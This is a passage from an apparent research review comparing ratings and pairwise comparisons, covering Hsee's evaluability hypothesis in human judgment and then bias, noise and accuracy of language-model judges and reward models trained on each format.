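| Price when seen alone (dollars) | 24 | 20 |
| Price when seen together (dollars) | 19 | 27 |

The price difference between dictionaries seen alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between separate and joint evaluation was highly significant.

Hsee explains the reversal with the *evaluability hypothesis*. Some attributes are hard to judge in isolation, and these matter more when people see two options side by side. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

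In the dictionary study, each option was better in one respect. For *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee designed options where one was simply worth more. One ice cream seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that it was overflowing. In another study, a dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, while a larger set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. These are the average prices people were willing to pay, in dollars:

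| | More, alone | Less, alone | More, together | Less, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 1.66 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| Dinnerware | 23.25 | 32.69 | 32.03 | 29.70 |

When people saw only one of the options, they were willing to pay more for the one that contained less. In a third study, students imagined receiving either a $45 scarf or a $55 coat. The scarf was near the top of its shop's price range for scarves, and the coat was near the bottom of the range for coats. Students who imagined receiving the scarf rated the giver as more generous (5.63 versus 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6).

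Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these three studies with 403 people in a preregistered replication. When people saw only one option, the preference for less appeared again in all three studies, though for ice cream it was weaker (0.32 standard deviations instead of 0.74). The results for joint evaluation held up less well. People who saw both ice creams again valued the larger amount more, but those who saw both dinnerware sets showed no clear preference for the larger one (an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23). Seeing both dinnerware sets may therefore remove the preference for less without reversing it.

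Each person in Hsee's separate evaluations saw only one option, so nobody contradicted themselves. A 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White is closer to the usual contrast between ratings and comparisons. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour in one of two ways: $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour, or $500 each. When choosing between the two, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable, but 71% rated the equal split higher when they rated outcomes one at a time. If both percentages held for the same group of people, at least 46% of them would choose the unequal split but rate the equal one higher.

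Evaluability can explain this result, since people can tell at once whether a split is equal but can't easily judge how good 500 dollars is without another amount to compare it with. Bazerman and two other colleagues later suggested instead that people rating a single outcome follow what they want, which is equal treatment, while people comparing two outcomes follow what they think they should want, which is more money. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation for this result, but point out that it is often hard to predict which attribute people want and which they think they should want.

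### Making an attribute easier to judge

If separate evaluation fails because people lack a reference point, giving them one should help. Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students. On a scale from 0 to 10, each student rated one fictional applicant's potential to succeed at university. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar foreign exam.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
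|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam gave almost the same rating whatever the score. Students who knew the average were better able to tell good scores from bad ones, but only those who knew the range clearly separated all four scores.

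The same kind of information can remove a reversal. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and one that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All of them knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only half were told that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. The average prices, in dollars, were:

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
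|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen alone | 212 | 256 |
| Range unknown, seen together | 228 | 204 |
| Range known, seen alone | 222 | 177 |
| Range known, seen together | 222 | 186 |

When students were given the range, they preferred the player with better sound whether they saw one player or both. This is the best evidence for the evaluability hypothesis, because giving the range makes an attribute easier to judge without making it more important. It also suggests that a rating scale could capture some of what judges otherwise notice only in a comparison, if it included examples that cover the attribute they find hard to assess.

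Ratings of teaching may have a similar weakness. In studies that Marsh reviewed in 1984, students rated slick lecturers who said little of substance above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness without a comparison but have no standard for how much a lecture should contain. He predicted that they would recognise the difference in content if they compared the lectures.

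### Circular choices

Comparisons can also conflict with each other. Suppose someone picks the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning differ by less than 5 percentage points, and otherwise picks the gamble with the better chance.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 5.00 |
| Y | 33% | 4.75 |
| Z | 36% | 4.50 |

This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z for the larger prizes, but Z over X for the better chance. Such circular choices are called *intransitive*. A person can make the same ones every time, so they aren't necessarily a sign of noise. In 1969 Tversky reported that some people consistently made intransitive choices between gambles of this kind. He had used a preliminary test to select the participants for his main experiment, so the result shows that such choices exist, but not that they are common.

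Single scores for each gamble, whether they are ratings or are estimated from comparisons, can't represent a cycle, because if X scores above Y and Y above Z, X must also score above Z. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either option winning in every comparison. Collecting more comparisons won't improve this prediction.

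A cycle in pooled answers doesn't prove that any individual is intransitive. If three judges rank the gambles X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by two votes to one, even though each judge is consistent.

Intransitive choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, seem to account for little of the conflict between choices and prices. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, a 1990 study by Tversky and others attributed perhaps 5% to 10% of the conflict to them. A study with only a few fixed gambles could miss people whose choices are intransitive for other gambles, so Loomes and Pogrebna used repeated choices over many amounts. They found that most people's choices were transitive after allowing for random variation. One score per item can therefore usually summarize a person's choices between such gambles reasonably well, but the same person's prices may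 require a different set of scores.

### What a test on AI outputs would need

Bansal and colleagues suggest that judges attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, which is close to the evaluability hypothesis. Their counts of reversals can't test this idea. Reversals in the two directions were about equally common, which would be true under either explanation if the order of the answers was arbitrary.

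A proper test of the evaluability hypothesis needs pairs of answers in which one is better on a quality that judges can easily assess in a single answer, and the other is better on a quality that is hard to assess without another answer to compare. Researchers could check how easy each quality is to assess by asking judges, as Hsee did, whether they know how good a given answer is on it. Noise should produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions. The hypothesis predicts that in most reversals, judges will rate the first answer higher but choose the second.

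The same judges would need to do three tasks: rate answers one at a time, rate two answers shown together, and choose between two answers. Comparing the first two tasks shows the effect of seeing both answers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of choosing instead of rating. Judges would also need to repeat each task in the same format, to show how often their judgments change even when the format doesn't. If reversals happen because one quality is hard to judge in isolation, giving some judges a reference for that quality should reduce them.

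### Which format shows what people really prefer?

Comparisons are more trustworthy than ratings when one option is objectively worth more. People who want ice cream have no good reason to pay more for 7 ounces than for 8, and they offer more for the 8 ounces when they see both servings. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people described one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The main difference was that people had considered alternatives when making the good decisions.

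But people usually live with one option at a time. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two models of loudspeaker, one that looks good and one that is ugly but sounds slightly better. Customers who listen to both may buy the ugly pair for its sound. At home, they will never notice the difference because they have nothing to compare it with, but they will see the speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004) suggest that people may also choose a tedious job that pays 70,000 dollars over an interesting one that pays 60,000, even if they would be happier in the interesting job.

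Hsee applies this argument to product testing. A company with two versions of a program can give each version to a different group and compare the groups' satisfaction, or give both versions to one group and ask which is better. Giving one group both versions is more likely to identify the objectively better one, but testing them separately may better predict how satisfied customers will be, because most customers will use only one version.

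In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) argues that the experiments show that people's preferences change, but not whether either way of evaluating is reliable. Deciding which preference to trust requires a standard from outside the experiment.

A user's satisfaction is only one such standard, and Hsee and colleagues limit their argument for separate evaluation mainly to decisions meant to produce a good experience. Someone who buys the smaller music dictionary may be happy with its clean cover for years but still be worse off when they look up a word that only the larger one contains.

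## Should a language model score answers singly or compare them?

A language model judge can also see one answer or two, depending on its prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt for each format. With the scoring prompt, the judge gets a question, some formatting rules and one answer, and rates how well the answer follows the rules from 1 to 7. With the comparison prompt, it gets two answers and chooses A, B, or C for a tie. Both prompts include instructions to check the rules one at a time and ignore length. The comparison prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers.

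### How to read a judge's reply

A language model assigns a probability to every word or number that could come next, and software then picks one. Some developers use only the number that the software picks. Others use the probabilities, which contain more information. Suppose a judge scores two answers and divides its probabilities like this:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most likely score | Average score |
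|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5 | 5.6 |
| Second answer | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 5 | 4.8 |

The most likely score is 5 for both answers, so they tie. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, puts the first answer ahead.

In a comparison, the judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so analysts usually ask twice and swap the order. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combine the two replies with this formula:

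$$p'_{XY} = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_{XY} + 1 - p_{YX}\right)$$

Here $p_{XY}$ is the probability of choosing X when X comes first, and $p_{YX}$ is the probability of choosing Y when Y comes first. If these are 70% and 60%, the judge favours whichever answer comes first. An analyst who looks only at the two choices would record a tie, but the formula puts X ahead with 55%.

### The case for comparing

By 2024, comparisons had a better reputation than single scores. Qian and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liusie and others for the view that language models' comparisons are more stable than their scores and closer to people's judgments.

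Later results depend on the judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. The judges scored the answers separately, scored both in one prompt, or chose between them. The table shows how often they favoured the right answer, with half credit for ties. Each figure uses probability-weighted averages and is the better of two results, one with a written explanation before the verdict and one without.

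| Judge | Scored separately | Scored together | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |

Only the strongest judge did better by comparing. Wang and colleagues think this is because a judge has to be more capable to make use of a second answer. Seeing both answers didn't help GPT-4o on this dataset unless it also had to choose. On their second dataset, MT-Bench, GPT-4o did nearly as well scoring both answers together (86.8%) as comparing them (87.3%), and worse scoring them separately (83.6%).

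How an analyst reads the scores can matter more than whether the model scores answers separately or compares them. When GPT-4o scored answers separately without a written explanation, its accuracy was 84.0% using the most likely score and 88.0% using the average. That gap was larger than the one between scoring and comparing. The most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the averages favoured the right answer 72% of the time. A study that uses only the most likely score therefore understates how accurate scoring can be.

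GPT-5, a much stronger judge, gained far more from comparing. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, it judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both formats. With half credit for ties, its scores agreed with the dataset's reference labels 60.5% of the time and its comparisons 80.6%. Most of the gain came from breaking ties, which made up 59.8% of pairs when it scored and 3.9% when it compared. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared those answers, its choices matched the labels 78.5% of the time. The overall agreement rates are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

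Stronger judges can produce less useful scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of a simulated lander and checked their verdicts against the reward the lander later earned. Both judges were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. The stronger judge, Flash, was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at comparing but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied.

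The automated graders of legal work also did better when they compared answers, but many of their choices may have come from a bias toward longer answers. Such bias is the main argument against comparisons.

### The case for scoring

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers for qualities they are supposed to ignore. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then told a language model to rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

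They built a second dataset from questions with three formatting rules each, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A program can check these rules, so the researchers could be sure that an answer and its rewritten version followed them equally well and that the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, comparisons | Ties on equal answers, scores | Ties on equal answers, comparisons |
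|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Comparisons flipped about 35% of the time and scores about 9%, and larger judges were no more resistant than small ones. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply on a leaderboard based on comparisons and moved less on one based on scores.

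The flips are harder to interpret than the ties. Averaged over the four judges, assertiveness flipped 35.5% of comparisons, long-windedness 35.2% and flattery 34.9%. Three such different traits seem unlikely to have almost exactly the same effect. A simpler explanation is that any rewrite by a capable model can tip a close comparison, perhaps because the new version reads better. The researchers could have tested this with a neutral rewrite that added no trait. They also had no independent check that the MT-Bench rewrites left quality unchanged.

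### Are scores robust or merely coarse?

A format that produces a tie in nine out of ten pairs is insensitive to almost any influence, including real differences in quality. Suppose two answers are each worth 6.0, and assertiveness improves a judge's impression of one by 0.3 points. If the judge scores them singly, 6.3 still rounds to 6 and the scores tie. In a comparison, the same 0.3 points decide the winner, even though the judge is equally biased in both formats.

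Tripathi and colleagues used the probability-weighted average described earlier. Two different answers would almost never get the same weighted average, so the scores were presumably rounded before the ties were counted. The top of the scale also limits what the test can show, because an answer that follows every rule deserves a 7, and making it more assertive can't raise its score.

Their variable-quality test is better evidence. They compared an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer assertive. The assertive tone made the two large judges' comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but their scores ranked the better answer higher about as often as they did without it. If the scores were merely coarse versions of the same biased impressions, they should have become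 less accurate too. Rounding can't explain why they didn't, because a tie would have counted as a failure.

This supports scoring when the criterion is explicit and failures are obvious. It doesn't show that scores can detect smaller differences, such as a slightly clearer explanation. The judges also gave their verdicts directly, although the prompt told them to check each rule in turn. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the three smaller judges were much less accurate at comparing answers when they didn't write an explanation first. Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Judges that work through the rules before choosing might be less easily distracted.

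Other studies have found biases that appear in comparisons but not in scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tests language models that judge recorded speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave louder recordings the same scores as the originals but preferred the louder one 59% of the time when it compared them. Several judges also preferred speech with richer content in comparisons, although their scores showed no consistent preference for it. Richer content may well be better, so the scores may also have failed to reflect a real difference in quality.

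Jeong and colleagues argue more broadly in *The Comparative Trap* (2025) that comparisons amplify the biases of language model judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* cites their work as a warning but adds that the effect depends on the task and the prompt. Its own results with GPT-5 also show a risk in relying on single scores. A developer who took those 3,662 tied scores as proof that the answers were equally good would have discarded pairwise preferences that were right more than three-quarters of the time.

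### Asking the same judge fifty times

A judge's verdict can also change when the answers stay the same, because the software usually picks each word at random according to its probability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and score each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The *flip rate*, the share of runs that don't match the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight questions per judge had flip rates above 20%.

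The paper concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change if the judge ran again. That estimate is too low because either run can go against the judge's usual verdict. If a judge favours one answer in 80% of runs, the flip rate is the other 20%, but two runs disagree 32% of the time. By the same calculation, the published flip rates for each question imply that two runs would disagree on at least 18% of pairs, or more than one in six.

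The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the paper concludes that comparisons show differences that aren't there. However, some of these gaps are probably real. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if the judges had rated the two answers equally in the long run, the answers' averages over 50 runs would typically differ by only about 0.1.

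Single scores would have been less stable than single comparisons, which had a flip rate of 14% on these close pairs. With this much noise, scoring each answer once would put the two in the wrong order about a third of the time if the true gap were 0.36, and about 40% of the time if it were 0.19. These estimates are rough, because the noise varied between questions and many whole-number scores would tie, but the flip rate is still not a reason to switch to scores.

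The pairs were close by design, with both answers averaging more than 9 out of 10, so these rates shouldn't be applied to pairs with a clear winner. They also shouldn't be applied to current models, because the two judges are small, older models from one company.

Developers can make verdicts more repeatable by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. They can also take a majority vote across repeated runs. Eleven runs were enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But a repeatable verdict can still depend on arbitrary choices. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions.

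### Order effects and cycles

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, favoured the first answer, based on answer A winning the majority in 21 of 29 questions. But the answers were shown in random order, and answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have preferred its own answers.

Swapping the order of the answers gives clearer evidence. Even the best judges in Feng and colleagues' tests were often inconsistent on close pairs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a far worse result for software tasks in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* When they swapped two pieces of translated code, GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 13% of the time, although random guessing among A, B and a tie would match 33% of the time. A result this far below chance suggests that the judge mostly chose by position.

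That paper recommends scoring over comparing, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Its most accurate method chose correctly in 65% of code translation pairs, and it kept its verdict in 21% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. When the verdict changes, at most one of the two can be right, so the method's average accuracy over both orders couldn't exceed 61%. The reported accuracy may come from one order only.

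Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the results removes a constant preference for one position, but the averaged choices can still form cycles. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 7.6% of cases for Llama-3-70B and 10.8% for the smaller Llama-3-8B. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three answers, so these judges were inconsistent but far from random.

Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 44% for eight small judges that compared six chatbot replies per dialogue for how engaging they were. With one winner per pair, six replies can't produce cycles in more than 40% of their sets of three, so the 44% probably includes order effects. A judge that always picked the first reply would appear to produce cycles in every set of three, because X would beat Y in one order and Y would beat X in the other.

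Cycles can still help an analyst decide how much to trust a judge when there are no human labels. Qian and colleagues added a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each judge $k$:

$$P_k(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)/\sigma_k}}$$

A judge with a large $\sigma_k$ responds weakly to differences in quality and has less influence on the final scores. The fitted values closely followed the judges' cycle rates, and judges with low values usually agreed more with people. On news summaries, the new term raised the correlation with human rankings only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The term also can't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

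### Picking the best of several answers

Developers often generate several answers to one question and have a judge pick the best, which is called best-of-n selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much of the possible benefit the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

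In the main test, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from differences between questions, since some questions had weak answers from every chatbot. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was 0.27. At least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of a sample of 500 questions, so the final pick was usually random.

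Scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores cut these ties to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This gain is much smaller than you would expect from GPT-5's success at comparing tied answers. Seeing both answers together may have given the judge information it lacked when scoring them one at a time.

Yet comparisons did worse than scores when the judges compared all six pairs among four answers:

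| Judge | Questions | Recovery, scores | Recovery, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The judges made one call for each of the six pairs, so they saw each pair in only one order, and any preference for the first or second position would have added errors. The samples are very small. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main test, a much larger difference than the one between formats. In a larger test with 3,741 questions, comparisons recovered 51.3% and scores recovered 20.7%, but almost none of those questions had comparisons for all six pairs.

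Using a better judge may help more than changing the format. On the sample of 500 questions, scores from GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible benefit, compared with 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 23.8% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls for four answers and 90 for ten, while scoring each answer once takes four and ten. A developer could avoid most of those calls by scoring every answer once and comparing only those tied for the top score, in both orders. The results on tied pairs suggest that this would help a judge like GPT-5 choose between open-ended answers. If the answers only have to follow explicit rules, a tie at the top may be correct, and comparing the tied answers could favor one just because it sounds more confident.

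## What does a reward model learn from each format?

Chatbot developers need scores for far more answers than people can judge, and prompting a large language model to judge each one is expensive. A reward model learns from a limited set of judgments and then scores the other answers. What it learns depends on whether those judgments are ratings or comparisons.

### Two training objectives

With ratings, the reward model tries to predict the rating $r_i$ of answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, and training minimises the squared error:

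$$L_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(r_i - \hat{r}(x_i, y_i)\right)^2$$

With comparisons, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier, averaged over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_i^+$ and a rejected answer $y_i^-$:

$$L_{\text{comparisons}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(\hat{r}(x_i, y_i^+) - \hat{r}(x_i, y_i^-)\right)$$

Squared error gives each answer's predicted score a target, the judges' average rating. If that average is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 are penalized equally. The Bradley-Terry loss sets a target only for the gap between two answers' scores. If one answer always wins, even the gap has no target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

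Suppose judges rate two answers to an easy question 6 and 5, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. A model trained on these ratings learns that both answers to the easy question are better than both answers to the hard one. If judges instead compared the two answers to each question, the data would show only that the first answer is better each time. A model trained on these comparisons could score both answers to the hard question above both answers to the easy one without raising the Bradley-Terry loss. The same network scores every question, so the difference in scores between questions isn't completely arbitrary, but nothing in the training corrects it if it's wrong.

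The level that a reward model learns from ratings also depends on how harsh or lenient the judges are. If programmers rate all the coding answers and are one point harsher than the other judges, the model will score coding answers one point too low.

A developer can pick the best of several answers to one question using only the differences between their scores, but removing bad answers from a dataset requires a threshold that means the same thing for every question. *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends its rating-trained models for this kind of filtering. Their scores usually stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), while the paper's best model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

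The two objectives can also rank answers differently when judges disagree. Suppose 60% of judges rate A 6 and B 5, and the other 40% rate A 2 and B 7. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But B has the higher average rating (5.8 versus 4.4), so the rating-trained model scores B higher. Which order is better depends on whether a five-point gap means the same to every judge.

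*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that comparisons are fundamentally limited because they don't record how strong a preference is. It reports that models trained on feedback that includes this information were rated as preferable and scored higher on preference benchmarks.

### Training a translation system on both formats

An early test of both formats came from machine translation. Researchers had first tried to train a system on 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles, but the results were disappointing, and they blamed unreliable ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore measured how reliable people were in each format before training on their judgments.

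They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems. They chose pairs with similar lengths but large differences in an automatic quality score. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the 400 pairs and could choose "no preference". They repeated a quarter of the items to measure intra-rater agreement.

The researchers also standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average and dividing by the student's standard deviation. This corrects for students who stretch the scale as well as for harsh and generous ones. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha:

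| | Inter-rater, ratings | Inter-rater, comparisons | Intra-rater, ratings | Intra-rater, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| All students, standardised | 0.28 | | 0.40 | |
| Most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Least disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Before any filtering, students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, and standardising the ratings put their agreement slightly ahead. Individual students were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when they compared, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). Keeping only the most consistent students improved ratings more than comparisons, while dropping the translations with the most varied judgments improved comparisons more. The filters differed in strictness between the formats, and the first kept 8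 of the 16 students who rated and 5 of the 14 who compared.

These alphas are not on a common scale either. Under the normal model used earlier, turning two judges' ratings into choices converts a correlation of 0.28 into a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.2. A correlation of 0.51 becomes 0.34 to 0.39, if no more than a fifth of the pairs are ties. This conversion removes the ratings' advantage over comparisons, although the comparisons benefited from pairs chosen for their large differences.

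Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each format. Because 800 translations is a small training set, they added 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. They tested each reward model on 1,314 new translations by correlating its scores with the amount of editing needed to turn each translation into a human one.

Finally, they used each reward model for reinforcement learning, which makes a translation system more likely to produce highly rewarded translations. They measured the result in BLEU, which measures how closely translations match human ones. The system scored 27.0 before this training. The correlations below have their sign reversed, so higher is better.

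| Source of judgments | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, comparisons | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Most consistent students | 0.23 | 0.13 | 28.1 | |
| Simulated | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings produced the better reward model and the better translation system, although the final difference was only 0.3 BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues see this as evidence that more reliable feedback leads to better training, but the last row suggests another explanation. The simulated judgments contained no human inconsistency, because they came from a formula that compares translations with human ones, yet ratings still had about twice the correlation.

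The test favoured ratings because it ranked translations of different sentences against one another. To do well, a reward model had to set its scores at the right overall level for each sentence. The students had only compared translations of the same sentence, and those comparisons don't show what that level should be. A reward model could therefore pick the better of two translations of the same sentence every time and still do badly on this test.

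The same problem may have affected the translation system. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtracted from each reward a running average of the rewards across all sentences. If one sentence has an arbitrarily high reward level, all of its translations look good, which adds noise. Many newer methods subtract the average reward of several answers to the same question, so the level cancels out.

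### Does each format favour its own model?

The disagreement between ratings and comparisons of Alpaca's answers matters more if it carries over to models trained on those judgments. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on each format. They used judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from humans. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, which their Bradley-Terry loss can't use, so about 24,600 remained.

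Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. When people compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and random picks won 33.9%.

Other people rated each answer on its own, and the researchers counted a win when Alpaca's answer had the higher rating. Choosing answers with the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 4.3 percentage points over choosing at random, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.0. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the model trained on a given format does better when answers are judged in that format.

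The results for people only partly support this. With 553 instructions, the 95% interval for the difference between two win rates is about 6 points either way, if the two sets of results are independent. The comparison-trained model's lead of 5.9 points under comparisons is at the edge of significance, and the rating-trained model's lead of 0.7 points under ratings could easily be chance. For the claim to hold, the gap between the models must change with the evaluation format. It changed by 6.6 points, but the interval is about 8 points either way. Both models answered the same instructions, so the true intervals may be narrower.

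Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in several ways with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. The table shows how far the comparison-trained model was ahead, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Evaluator | Lead under comparisons | Lead under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | 5.9 | −0.7 |
| Smaller reward models | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.4 | −5.7 |
| Smaller reward models, ratings turned into comparisons | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3 | −4.0 |
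| Alpaca retrained on the chosen answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.3 | −1.0 |

The signs follow the same pattern in all four experiments, which is better evidence than any one row. But the experiments reuse the same instructions and judgments, so they are not four independent tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training judgments and did the evaluation. If it has stable tendencies in each format, a reward model will learn them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo will then favor responses that reflect them, even if neither format captured what people want.

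The third row helps separate the effect of the judgments from that of the training objective. In that experiment, the researchers converted the ratings into winners and losers, so both reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss. The pattern remained, which suggests that the judgments were responsible. However, the conversion excluded the 57% of pairs that had equal ratings.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

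Most datasets contain only one of the two formats, so a difference between reward models could come from different questions or annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has both ratings and pairwise comparisons for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models, all from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs.

They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinary version uses only the winner. The other two use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

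$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{r}^+ - \hat{r}^- - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\hat{r}^+ - \hat{r}^-)$$

The margin version requires a larger gap for a stronger preference. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating a pair two or three times in the training data. These are the scores on RewardBench, where "hard chat" means choosing between a good answer and a great one:

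| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best version of each format scored almost the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. That gap would be about nine pairs if every pair counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgments, which here means using the strength of each preference.

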